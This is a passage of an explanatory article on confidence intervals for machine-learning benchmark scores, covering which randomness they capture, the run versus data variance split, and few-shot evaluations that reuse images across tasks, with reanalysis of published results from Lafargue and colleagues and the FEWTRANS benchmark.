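# Confidence intervals for machine-learning benchmark comparisons: which randomness they capture and which they miss

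## What does a confidence interval on a benchmark score claim?

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed collection of test cases with known answers, such as labelled photographs, exam questions or programming problems. Researchers run a model on the cases and report the share it gets right, called the accuracy, as its score. Some add a confidence interval, a range around the score that shows how far chance may have moved it. These intervals matter most when two methods have similar scores and the difference could be due to chance.

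Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and finds that AI companies often leave the error bars on their charts unlabelled. Without a label, readers can't tell which formula a company used or which parts of the evaluation it treated as random. Both affect the length of the bar, and there is no standard practice for deciding which parts to treat as random.

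### From a score to an interval

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly. Its accuracy in that run is exactly 80%. Uncertainty arises when we use that figure to estimate something broader, such as the model's accuracy over all questions of the same kind. Another 500 questions would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much the figure would typically vary.

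The calculation starts from the standard deviation, the typical distance of single scores from their average. Each question here scores 1 or 0, and when a share p of them score 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which for 80% comes to 0.4. An average of n independent scores varies less than one score does, because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. For right-or-wrong scoring, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes this as

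SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. Because of the square root, precision is expensive: halving this standard error would take 2,000 questions.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance is approximately normally distributed, even if each draw is only a zero or a one. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that is 80% ± 3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%.

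Not all published error bars use that multiplier. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, plots one standard error on either side of the score, which in the example would give a bar from 78.2% to 81.8%. As Arawjo points out, a bar of one standard error corresponds to about 68% confidence, so a reader who wants the 95% interval has to roughly double the bar.

### What the 95% refers to

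Jerzy Neyman laid the formal foundation for confidence intervals in the 1930s. Following him, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines a 95% interval as one produced by a procedure whose intervals have a 95% probability of containing the true value in repeated sampling. Statisticians call this property coverage. Suppose a model's true accuracy over all questions of the benchmark's kind is 78%, and a thousand evaluators each draw their own 500 questions and compute a 95% interval. Their intervals will differ, but about 950 will contain 78%.

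The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true accuracy if the procedure were repeated many times. Any one interval, such as 76.5% to 83.5%, either contains the true accuracy or does not. Neyman asked whether the probability could be applied to an interval already computed, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative". Morey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately useless procedure. It takes two measurements and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 50%, but anyone who sees the resulting interval knows whether it contains the true value.

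Another misreading treats the interval as the range into which a repeat of the study will fall. *On variation and uncertainty* cites a figure from Cumming and colleagues that puts the chance of a repeat's average landing inside the original 95% interval at about 83%. The chance is below 95% because the repeat has its own random error in addition to the original's.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a 95% interval has 95% coverage only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. One of these is that the sample is large enough for the normal curve to fit. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites work by Bowyer and colleagues in which intervals from the central limit theorem fell short of their nominal coverage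 on small benchmarks. Adding questions fixes that problem, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between the repetitions in the calculation and the repetitions the reader has in mind.

### Repetitions of what?

An evaluator can repeat an evaluation in several ways. They can run the same trained model on the same questions again, since language models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer differently each time. They can retrain the model from scratch with a new seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. They can also collect new questions or photographs from the same source, choose new classes (the categories a model has to tell apart), or switch to other datasets. In few-shot image classification, evaluators mostly assemble new small tasks from images they already have. Anything the evaluator does not redraw, whether lucky or unlucky, affects every repetition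 in the same way, so it adds nothing to the width of the confidence interval.

Suppose the model with the 80% score always gets 350 of the 500 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets each of the remaining 100 right half the time. If the evaluator only reruns the model on the same questions, only those 100 can change the score, and the standard error is √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 1.0 point. With new questions, the standard error is again the full 1.8 points. The table adds two more cases, each with its own assumption.

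| What the evaluator redraws | Assumption behind the 80% | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to the same questions | 100 questions are coin flips, the other 400 certain | 1.0 | 78.0% to 82.0% |
| The questions, with one answer to each | All 500 are independent | 1.8 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| Reading passages with five questions each | The model gets all five right or all five wrong | 4.0 | 72.2% to 87.8% |
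| The training seed | Three trained models score 79%, 80% and 81% on the same questions | 0.6 | 77.5% to 82.5% |

(With only three trained models the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.3. It comes from Student's t distribution, which replaces the normal curve in small samples.)

If a model answered the same 400 questions correctly and the same 100 incorrectly on every run, its interval for reruns would have zero width, but its interval for new questions would still be ± 3.5 points. Real benchmarks can come close to this case. Ye notes that this is roughly what happens when a model solves nearly every problem either almost always or almost never.

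Run variance is the variation in a score from rerunning a model on the same items, and data variance is the variation from which items happened to be collected. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise and data noise. Run variance is noticeable on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, where *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

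Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems from the website LeetCode and computed alternative confidence intervals for their scores. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash's score of 81.2% is 4.4 points wide from end to end if the score is meant to describe only those 99 problems, and 13.3 points wide if it is meant to apply to new problems. Treating the model's 495 answers as responses to 495 separate questions gives a width of 6.9 points, almost exactly the ± 3.5 of the worked example, but that interval is not appropriate for either purpose.

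The same paper then reports coverage on simulated data modelled on another system, Qwen-Plus. The interval built for the fixed problems contained the model's average on those problems 93.6% of the time, but contained its average over the wider population of problems 34.7% of the time. The "95%" printed beside an interval can therefore be nearly right or badly wrong, depending on which average the reader wants the interval to contain.

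The effect also appears at the level of whole languages. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) compares language models across 61 languages and computes standard errors twice, once with the languages fixed and once with the languages redrawn as well. Redrawing the languages raised the standard errors considerably, to at least half a point of F1 for every model. F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

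Some papers state which randomness their intervals cover. *CodeLift* (2026), a paper on training coding models, resamples only the software issues in its test set, so it describes its intervals as variation across issues, with the trained models and their sampled attempts fixed. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives one interval for training seeds on a fixed test set and another for test items with the trained models fixed. It does not interpret differences that neither kind of interval resolves. It also warns that, with three seeds, the true standard deviation between seeds could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one.

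### The quantity and the population

The quantity a confidence interval should contain is called the estimand. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, take the term from guidelines for clinical trials and distinguish it from the estimator and the estimate. The estimator is the calculation, here counting the correct answers and dividing by 500. The estimate is the result, 80%. In their framework, an evaluator has to define the estimand by specifying the metric, the population of cases, how the data are obtained and handled, and how the individual measurements combine into one figure.

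Most benchmark reports don't specify the population of inference, which is the set of cases, real or hypothetical, that a score is meant to represent. It may be just the 500 questions, or it may be what Miller calls a super-population, a hypothetical, infinite pool from which the 500 count as a random sample. The recipe and the 80% are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the score which population it is meant to represent.

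Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, compares them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of the questions, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

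Sometimes the data are already the whole population. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) considers language models that sort research abstracts for a literature review. Once every abstract for that review has both a true label and a predicted one, sampling error has no meaning for the review itself, and an interval has to describe some other stated population, such as future reviews. Researchers disagree about which population suits an ordinary benchmark.

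### Few-shot tasks, and drawing with or without replacement

Few-shot classification tests whether a method can learn new categories from a handful of examples. *Oops, I Sampled It Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a test portion of CUB, a collection of bird photographs, that contains 1,770 images. To build one few-shot task, a program picks five species at random and then 20 photographs of each. The method learns from five labeled photographs of each species, called support images, and then has to name the species in the other 15, called query images. The task therefore has 25 support images and 75 query images, and a method that names 60 of the 75 correctly has an accuracy of 80% on it. Many papers call such a task an episode and describe its format as "5-way, 5-shot".

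Scores vary widely from task to task, so evaluators build many tasks, commonly 600, and average the accuracies. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the task accuracies divided by √600. The program almost always draws with replacement, returning the photographs to the pool after each task so that later tasks can use them again. Six hundred tasks need 60,000 photographs, so each of the 1,770 appears about 34 times on average. If the program draws without replacement, each photograph can appear in only one task, and the collection runs out after 17 tasks at most.

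The formula requires independent tasks, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Tasks drawn with replacement meet this condition if the 1,770 photographs are treated as fixed, because each task is then a new random selection from them. The tasks are not independent if they are used as evidence about bird photographs in general, because an unusually clear set of sparrow pictures would raise the score in every task that used it.

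Lafargue and colleagues call an interval closed if it describes repeating the evaluation on exactly the same data, and open if it describes repeating it on new data from the same source. The closed interval should contain the method's average accuracy over all the tasks that could be made from these 1,770 photographs, and the open interval should contain its average over tasks made from all the photographs the source could supply. The same labels apply to language models. For the 500 questions, the rerun interval of ± 2.0 points is closed and the new-question interval of ± 3.5 points is open.

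Drawing with replacement is not in itself a mistake, and the bootstrap, a standard way of computing intervals, relies on it. A program draws 500 items with replacement from the 500 available, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Each redrawn set is as large as the original, so the width of the interval still reflects 500 items. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 repetitions and notes that their number affects only the precision of the calculation and does not count as additional data. In few-shot evaluation, however, the number of tasks is the divisor in the formula, and an evaluator can raise it without adding any images. Going from 600 tasks to 6,000 on the same 1,770 images would cut the closed interval to about a third of its width.

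## What does an interval built from resampled few-shot tasks leave out?

The usual few-shot interval measures how much an average score varies with the random choice of tasks, but not how much it varies with the choice of images collected for the dataset. On a small dataset, the omitted variation can be several times larger than the reported variation, and drawing more tasks does not reduce it.

### The standard procedure

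Lafargue and colleagues write out the procedure that most few-shot papers follow. A program assembles T random tasks, each from five classes with 20 images apiece, and returns the images to the pool after each one. It records the method's accuracy on each task, Aₜ. At the end it computes the mean of the T accuracies, Ā, and their standard deviation, s, and reports

Ā ± 1.96 s / √T.

The custom of using 600 tasks goes back to the early papers of the field. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) averaged its accuracies on miniImageNet over 600 test tasks and reported 95% intervals. MiniImageNet contains 60,000 photographs in 100 classes, and the paper set aside 20 classes, or 12,000 photographs, for testing. Later in 2017, *Learning to Compare* cited this set-up and also averaged over 600 tasks. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep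 Networks* (2017) labels its error margins as 95% confidence intervals over tasks.

Some later papers draw far more tasks. *Laplacian Regularized Few-Shot Learning* (2020) uses 10,000 and describes this as following standard settings, although Lafargue and colleagues find that 600 is more common. With 100 images per task, each of the 12,000 miniImageNet test images appears on average five times across 600 tasks and about 83 times across 10,000.

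A single task is a poor guide to a method's average accuracy, so evaluators have good reason to draw many. In *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020), one method's accuracy on 10,000 miniImageNet tasks ranged from 55.6% to 98%. This variation came mainly from the choice of classes, since some sets of five are much easier to tell apart than others. The choice of support images within the classes mattered less.

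### Splitting the variance

Let D be the dataset, meaning the particular images collected, and let μ(D) be the method's average accuracy over every task that could be assembled from D. With unlimited tasks, an evaluator would learn μ(D) exactly, but not the method's average accuracy for the source of the images, because a second dataset collected in the same way would have a somewhat different average.

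The law of total variance separates the two uncertainties. It holds for any random quantity that depends on a dataset and on something further, and for the mean accuracy it reads

Var(Ā) = Var(E[Ā | D]) + E[Var(Ā | D)],

where E is an average and the bar means "with D held fixed". The average of Ā with D held fixed is μ(D). With D held fixed the tasks are also independent of one another. *Adaptive Instrument Design for Indirect Experiments* (2023) uses the same fact about averages over random subsets in an unrelated setting. The variance of a mean of T independent scores is the variance of one score divided by T, so

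Var(Ā) = Var(E[A | D]) + E[Var(A | D)] / T,

where A is the accuracy on a single random task. The first term is the data variance, written τ² from here on. The second is the resampling variance of a single task, σ², divided by T. In short,

Var(Ā) = τ² + σ²/T.

The evaluator controls the number of tasks, T, which appears only in the second term. As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first does not change.

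The reported interval includes only the second term. Suppose that unusually sharp photographs raise the accuracy on every task by two points. The mean also rises by two points, so each task's distance from the mean stays the same, and so does s. A standard deviation computed within one dataset is unaffected by anything that shifts all its tasks equally. On average, s² equals σ², with no contribution from τ², so s²/T estimates σ²/T.

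Lafargue and colleagues say this happens when T becomes large and tasks begin to reuse images. But by the formula, s²/T estimates only the resampling part at any T. With few tasks, σ²/T is so large that leaving out τ² makes little difference.

The same result has an equivalent form in terms of correlation. When the dataset is itself a random draw, the scores of two tasks from it tend to be high together or low together, with a correlation of ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²). The variance of the mean is then

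Var(Ā) = (τ² + σ²)/T × [1 + (T − 1)ρ].

When ρ = 0, the bracket equals 1 and the usual formula is correct. T − 1 multiplies the correlation, so even a very small ρ matters when there are hundreds of tasks.

### An example with texture photographs

DTD is a collection of texture photographs with 120 images for each of 47 textures. Lafargue and colleagues test on 840 of these images, which amounts to seven textures. Six hundred tasks of 100 images make 60,000 draws from those 840, so each image appears about 71 times.

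For one method, a simple classifier on top of the image model CLIP, they report an interval of ± 0.52 points at 600 tasks. Working backwards, the accuracies of single tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.52 × √600 / 1.96 = 6.5 points. The scores contain no comparable figure for the data, so assume for illustration that the average accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from one collection of 840 images to another. The usual calculation gives

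1.96 × √(6.5²/600) = 0.52,

and the full one gives

1.96 × √(1.5² + 6.5²/600) = 3.0.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tasks. Its last column gives the share of datasets whose reported interval would contain the method's average accuracy over the whole source, if the scores are normally distributed.

| Tasks | Uses of each image | Reported interval | Interval with data variance | Actual coverage of the reported interval |
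|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | ± 1.8 | ± 3.4 | 69% |
| 600 | 71 | ± 0.52 | ± 3.0 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 238 | ± 0.28 | ± 3.0 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1,190 | ± 0.13 | ± 2.9 | 7% |

Going from 600 tasks to 10,000 makes the reported interval four times narrower, but the uncertainty about textures from this source hardly changes. The larger experiment therefore misleads a reader more if they apply the interval to the source. All four reported intervals are sound when applied only to these 840 images.

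The correlation behind these figures is only 0.05, yet the 600 tasks are as informative about the source as 19 tasks that each had their own freshly collected images. Adding more tasks from the 840 images could never provide more information than 20 such tasks.

The data spread of 1.5 points is an assumption, but even if it were only 0.5 points, the full interval at 600 tasks would be ± 1.1, still twice the reported one. The data spread also has an upper limit, because each texture has 120 images and a task takes 20 of them, so it is always possible to build six tasks with no image in common, whichever textures each task draws. The average over all possible tasks can't be less precise than the average over six such tasks, so τ² is at most (τ² + σ²)/6. With σ at 6.5 points, τ is at most 2.9 points and the full interval at most ± 5.7. This limit treats the seven textures as fixed and the images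 of each as independent. If the score is meant to describe other textures too, the data variance also has to include the choice of textures, and it could be larger.

### The mean as an incomplete U-statistic

An average of this kind is a U-statistic, which statisticians have studied since Wassily Hoeffding's work in the 1940s. It is computed by applying a function, called the kernel, to every subset of k observations in a sample of n and averaging the results. A simple example is the average absolute difference in height over every pair of people in a sample. In few-shot evaluation, the observations are images, each subset is a task, and the kernel is the method's accuracy on that task.

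The 840 texture images allow more than 10¹³⁰ different few-shot tasks, too many for anyone to compute the complete average. Evaluators average over a random selection of tasks, which makes the result an incomplete U-statistic. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (Clémençon, Bellet and Colin, 2015) traces incomplete U-statistics to a 1976 paper by Blom. It also covers a version with several separate samples, which suits few-shot tasks because evaluators draw the images class by class.

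When each subset is a fresh draw from all possible subsets, the variance of the incomplete average over T of them is

Var(incomplete) = (1 − 1/T) Var(complete) + (1/T) Var(one subset).

Clémençon and colleagues give this formula, as does *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics* (Xu, Zhu and Shao, 2022). For few-shot tasks, the complete average has variance τ², and the score on one task has variance τ² + σ² when the dataset is also random. Substituting these into the formula gives τ² + σ²/T again.

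Hoeffding's own formula shows where τ² comes from. For subsets of size k from n observations,

Var(complete) = Σ P(d) × Cov(d), summed over d from 1 to k,

where P(d) is the probability that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly d observations, and Cov(d) is the covariance between the scores of two subsets that do. *On Finite-sample Concentration of Median of Incomplete U-Statistics* (2026) restates the formula and, like the derivation above, goes from complete to incomplete averages through the law of total variance. In the texture example two random tasks share about 12 of their 100 images on average. They also share at least three of their five textures, since there are only seven to choose from. Almost every pair of tasks therefore has something in common, and each pair contributes to the covariance.

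Xu and colleagues came to the problem from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. They rearrange Hoeffding's formula into

Var(complete) = Var(one subset) − (average variance among subsets of the same data).

In the texture example this is 44.5 − 42.25 = 2.25, or 1.5². The subtracted term is the spread among tasks from one dataset, which s² measures. The usual few-shot interval uses that spread, divided by T, as the whole uncertainty. The first term, the variance of a single task on fresh data, has to be estimated from subsets that share no observations, as Xu and colleagues do.

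Reusing images still makes the score itself more precise, although the printed interval is much too narrow. Among unbiased estimators, the complete U-statistic has the smallest variance, and an incomplete one has nearly as small a variance when T is large. Under the assumptions of the texture example, the standard error would be 2.7 points for six tasks that share no images, compared with 1.5 points for 600 overlapping tasks.

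Most of the gain also comes early. Clémençon and colleagues prove that, when choosing the best rule by its average score, using a number of subsets proportional to the number of observations gives about the same learning rate as using all of them. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) similarly concludes that, for error rates from repeated splits of a dataset, a demanding but feasible number of repetitions comes satisfactorily close to the complete average. In the texture example, the true standard error has already fallen to 1.6 points at 100 tasks, and the remaining 500 tasks lower it to 1.5.

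### Current practice: the FEWTRANS benchmark

Testing on more tasks is still the standard answer to noisy few-shot scores. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FEWTRANS, a benchmark of ten image datasets for comparing pre-trained models and the methods that adapt them to new tasks. They criticize earlier papers for testing a model on a single task, or on about three, and reporting no error bars. When they tested the model DINOv2-small on satellite photographs with one support image per class, the range covering 95% of tasks ran from below 50% accuracy to above 80%.

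Luo and colleagues call this a "sampling lottery" and recommend that evaluators "sample more tasks to make the confidence interval small enough". FEWTRANS samples 600 tasks per dataset, 6,000 in all, and fixes the random seed so that every method gets the same tasks. Sampling this many tasks solves the problem they describe, because 600 tasks are enough to estimate a model's average on a dataset precisely, which one task can't do.

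Whether the intervals apply beyond the ten datasets depends on whether images recur across tasks. Luo and colleagues largely follow the sampling rules of *Meta-Dataset* (2019), an earlier collection of image datasets. A program picks a dataset, then classes, then support and query images from those classes. They draw between two and 15 classes for most tasks and at most ten support images per class. They do not describe removing used images before sampling the next task.

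Such a step would be impossible on the smaller datasets. The main evaluation on DTD uses 37 of the textures, with 4,440 images in total. Six hundred tasks averaging 8.5 classes each include 5,100 classes, counting repeats. Even with only one support and one query image per class, they would need 10,200 images, more than twice the number available. The aircraft dataset is also too small, with 8,000 images in its 80 classes. Larger datasets allow more variety among the images, but their classes still recur. On Quick Draw, a set of amateur drawings, each of the 276 classes appears in about 18 of the 600 tasks.

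The FEWTRANS intervals are therefore closed. For the larger model DINOv2-base, Luo and colleagues report 82.6% ± 0.9 on DTD, where the 0.9 reflects how much the accuracy would vary if they drew another 600 tasks from the same 4,440 photographs. They discuss statistical independence only for a dataset of action videos, where they take frames from separate clips because frames from one clip resemble each other. This makes the images in that dataset less alike, but different tasks can still use the same images.

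Their significance test has the same scope. It compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones. Over a reported 6,000 tasks, LoRA scores 0.85 points higher, with a p-value of 9 × 10⁻⁷. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good on average. Luo and colleagues attribute the low p-value to the large number of tasks. They conclude that the methods hardly differ in practice because the effect size is small. They measure it with Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which is 0.22.

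They are right about the influence of the number of tasks, and their own figures show how strong it is. The test statistic is d × √T, where T is the number of tasks. With d = 0.22 and T = 6,000, it is about 17, which gives a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰. The published value fits about 500 tasks instead, and the results for the ten separate datasets fit about 50 tasks each, not the stated 600. So the same small difference can have a p-value of one in a million or below 10⁻⁶⁰, depending only on how many tasks a program drew from the same images. Both p-values concern the average over tasks from these ten datasets. A test for newly collected images would also require an estimate of how much the difference between the two methods varies from one collection to the next, which more tasks from the old images can't provide.

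## How much do intervals change when no image is used twice?

Lafargue and colleagues evaluated the same models on 600 few-shot tasks that reused images and again on tasks that used no image twice. Without reuse, the confidence intervals were about four to eleven times as wide on the four smallest datasets but narrower on the two largest. The average scores also changed, by up to nine points on one dataset, although both evaluations drew on the same images.

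### Drawing until the images run out

The experiment copies its set-up from *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which tested few-shot methods on 2,000 tasks from each dataset in Meta-Dataset. Lafargue and colleagues used all ten datasets except ImageNet and cut the number of tasks per dataset to the customary 600, which is also the minimum for an interval on the *Meta-Dataset* leaderboard. As with the bird photographs, each task has 20 images from each of five classes.

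Two image models from 2021, CLIP and DINO, convert the photographs into lists of numbers called features. The models' age makes no difference to the statistics. The results in the table below come from logistic regression, which fits a simple classifier to the features of the 25 support images. The experiment also includes fine-tuning the image model for each task.

To avoid reuse, the program first looks for classes that still have at least 20 unused images. If there are five or more, it picks five at random, draws 20 images from each and removes those images from the pool. It repeats this until fewer than five classes qualify. The interval is then

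Ā ± t s / √T,

where t is the Student multiplier, about 2.4 for seven or eight tasks and close to 1.96 when T is large.

The size of the dataset therefore determines T. T is at most the number of images divided by 100, so the 840 texture photographs of DTD allow no more than eight tasks. The program can stop earlier if the remaining images belong to too few classes.

The number of tasks the program made from each small dataset follows from the published averages. Each task has 75 query images, so an average over T tasks is a whole number of correct answers divided by 75T. DINO with logistic regression scored 86.10% on DTD, which is 452 correct answers out of 525, or seven tasks. Eight tasks would have 600 answers and could give 86.00% or 86.17%, but nothing in between. For each of the four smallest datasets, only one number of tasks fits all four published averages: seven for DTD, 11 for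 the flowers, 14 for the aircraft and 15 for the birds. On DTD the program used 700 photographs, and the other 140 came from too few textures to make an eighth task.

The table gives the scores for CLIP with logistic regression. For the five larger datasets, the number of tasks is the upper limit calculated by dividing by 100.

| Dataset | Test images | Tasks without reuse | Score with reuse (600 tasks) | Score without reuse | Ratio of widths |
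|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 7 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 | 8.7 |
| VGG Flower | 1,425 | 11 | 98.30 ± 0.23 | 99.39 ± 0.84 | 3.7 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 14 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 | 6.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 15 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 | 6.7 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 13,180 | up to 131 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 | 1.8 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | up to 134 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 | 2.1 |
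| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | up to 392 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 | 1.1 |
| MSCOCO (common objects) | 151,545 | up to 1,515 | 72.27 ± 0.78 | 67.97 ± 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Quickdraw (amateur drawings) | 7,710,295 | up to 77,102 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 | 0.5 |

### Reading the widths

With reuse, the intervals have similar widths because every dataset gets 600 tasks. They are narrowest for the flower and bird datasets, where CLIP is almost always right and the task scores vary little. Without reuse, the flower interval extends to an impossible accuracy of 100.2%, because a symmetric interval fits poorly so close to 100%.

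In Lafargue and colleagues' table, the open interval is on average 4.0 times as wide as the closed one, across 36 pairs of intervals (nine datasets, two models, two methods). The ratio averages about 7.4 on the four smallest datasets and 1.3 on the other five. Their text says instead that the closed intervals are on average 3.8 times larger than the open ones, most likely because the two terms were swapped.

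Most of this pattern comes from the number of tasks. Reducing the tasks from 600 to seven widens an interval by a factor of √(600/7), or 9.3, and the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution raises that to 11.6. The four ratios on DTD lie between 8.7 and 11.3. With only seven tasks, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so ratios somewhat below 11.6 are unsurprising.

The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much data variance the usual interval leaves out. In the notation of the previous section, the closed interval is based on σ²/600 and the open one on (τ² + σ²)/7. Suppose the data variance τ² were zero, so that a new collection of texture photographs would always give the same average. The closed interval would then be correct even for new photographs, but the open one would still be more than eleven times as wide because it uses only seven tasks. An open interval of ± 4.5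 points accurately reflects what seven separate tasks can show about textures from this source. This doesn't mean the published ± 0.52 should have been ± 4.5, because the average over 600 overlapping tasks is a more precise estimate than the average over seven.

The number of tasks also explains why the open interval can be narrower. Lafargue and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that closed intervals may be a fair approximation on very large datasets. That is right as far as the images are concerned, because six hundred tasks draw hardly any of the 7.7 million Quickdraw images twice. The two ways of sampling are then almost the same, and with equal numbers of tasks the two intervals would have nearly equal widths. The classes still recur, which is a separate problem.

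Quickdraw's published open interval is ± 0.36, but sampling until the images ran out would give about 77,000 tasks and an interval of about ± 0.06. The evaluation with reuse had 600 tasks and an interval of ± 0.66. If task scores vary equally in both evaluations, the one without reuse had about 600 × (0.66/0.36)², or 2,017, tasks. The other three combinations of model and method give between 1,920 and 1,980, so the program seems to have stopped at 2,000. Luo and colleagues used 2,000 tasks in 2023, and Lafargue and colleagues built on the code from that paper, so they may have inherited the limit. The algorithm that Lafargue and colleagues published stops only when the images run out.

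The main claim in the 2023 paper by Luo and colleagues is that the ranking of training methods doesn't depend on how the trained model is later adapted to a task, and that the ranking of adaptation methods doesn't depend on how the model was trained. They define training method B as ranking at least level with method A if the top of B's interval lies above the bottom of A's under every adaptation method. Overlapping intervals therefore count in favour of a consistent ranking. Wider intervals usually weaken a claim that one method beats another, but here they would make the condition easier to meet, so meeting it would be weaker evidence.

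### The averages moved as well

On Traffic Signs, CLIP's average score fell from 82.99% to 77.02% when the interval was computed differently, although such a change should affect only the interval's width. The drop is about nine times its standard error, and each average lies far outside the other's interval. With DINO, the average fell 8.1 points for logistic regression and 9.3 for fine-tuning.

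Lafargue and colleagues say closed and open results differ because they answer different questions. They explain a reversed verdict between two methods on Traffic Signs by saying that the dataset favours one of them. But both averages come from the same 39,252 images, so the program without reuse can't show whether traffic signs outside the dataset are harder. They don't discuss other causes, so the explanations below are inferences from their figures and the published code notes.

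If every class has the same number of images, both samplers have the same expected accuracy. The exhaustion program then treats all classes alike, so every set of five classes is equally likely to form its first task, its second task, and so on. Within a class, every image is equally likely to be drawn. Each task, taken alone, therefore has the same expected accuracy as a task drawn with replacement. The measured averages may differ by chance, because the classes are unequal in size, or because something else in the two evaluations differed.

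### Chance: the aircraft photographs

Chance is most plausible as an explanation when the dataset is small and its classes are of equal size. The aircraft set has 100 photographs of each of 15 aircraft types, and CLIP's average on it fell by 5.9 points. The program without reuse divides the photographs into tasks once, at random. This division determines which aircraft must be distinguished in the same task and which photographs serve as support images, so a different division would give a different average.

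The law of total variance shows how large this effect can be. The average over all possible partitions is μ(D), the method's average over every task in the dataset. If tasks without shared images count as independent, the variance of one partition's average around μ(D) is

(τ² + σ²)/T − τ² = σ²/T − τ²(1 − 1/T),

which is never more than σ²/T. Working back from the interval of ± 0.85, σ is about 10.6 points for CLIP with logistic regression. With 14 tasks, the standard error of a single partition is then at most 10.6/√14, or 2.8 points.

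The fall of 5.9 points is 2.1 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. For DINO with logistic regression, the fall is 5.4 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which would happen about 8% of the time. The similar falls in all four combinations add little evidence if the methods used the same 14 tasks, because one unlucky partition would lower all four results. Such a fall could also have occurred on any of four small datasets, and the probability that at least one of them shows a 4% event is about 15%.

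Chance could therefore explain the fall on aircraft, but only if the data variance is small. If τ were two points, the formula would give a standard error of 2.1 points, and the same fall would be nearly three standard errors. CLIP's average on DTD rose by 4.4 points, an unremarkable change of at most 1.8 standard errors.

On the larger datasets, chance alone doesn't explain the changes in the averages. CLIP's average fell by 4.3 points on MSCOCO, about eight times the standard error of the change. On Fungi, CLIP's average rose by 3.9 points (3.7 standard errors) and DINO's rose by 4.4 points (5.4 standard errors).

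### Unequal classes

When classes differ in size, the exhaustion program doesn't give them equal weight. For example, a dataset might have ten types of traffic sign, five rare ones with 100 photographs each and five common ones with 1,000 each. A sampler that reuses images puts every type in half of the tasks. Without reuse, each rare type has enough photographs for only five tasks, so the rare types run out after about ten tasks. The remaining tasks, about 45 of them, all contain the same five common types.

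Suppose a method averages 80% over random sets of five types but 70% on the five common ones. With reuse, its score is about 80%. Without reuse it is about

(10 × 80 + 45 × 70) / 55 = 71.8%.

The score falls by eight points although the method and the photographs stay the same. The two samplers now estimate different averages. The first weights all classes equally, and the second gives most of the weight to the most common ones. This shifts the score down if the common classes look alike, as speed-limit signs do, and up if they are easy to tell apart. The Student interval is also harder to justify because it assumes that all tasks come from one distribution, and here the later tasks differ systematically from the earlier ones.

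Lafargue and colleagues mention that real image datasets are often unbalanced, but they give no class sizes, and their formula for the number of tasks assumes equal classes. Three details in their results fit this explanation:

- Omniglot has 20 drawings of every character, and a task takes 20 images per class, so each character can be used exactly once. The averages moved by less than 0.8 points.
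- On Quickdraw, 2,000 tasks use at most 200,000 of the 7.7 million drawings, so the classes keep their equal weight. The averages moved by less than half a point.
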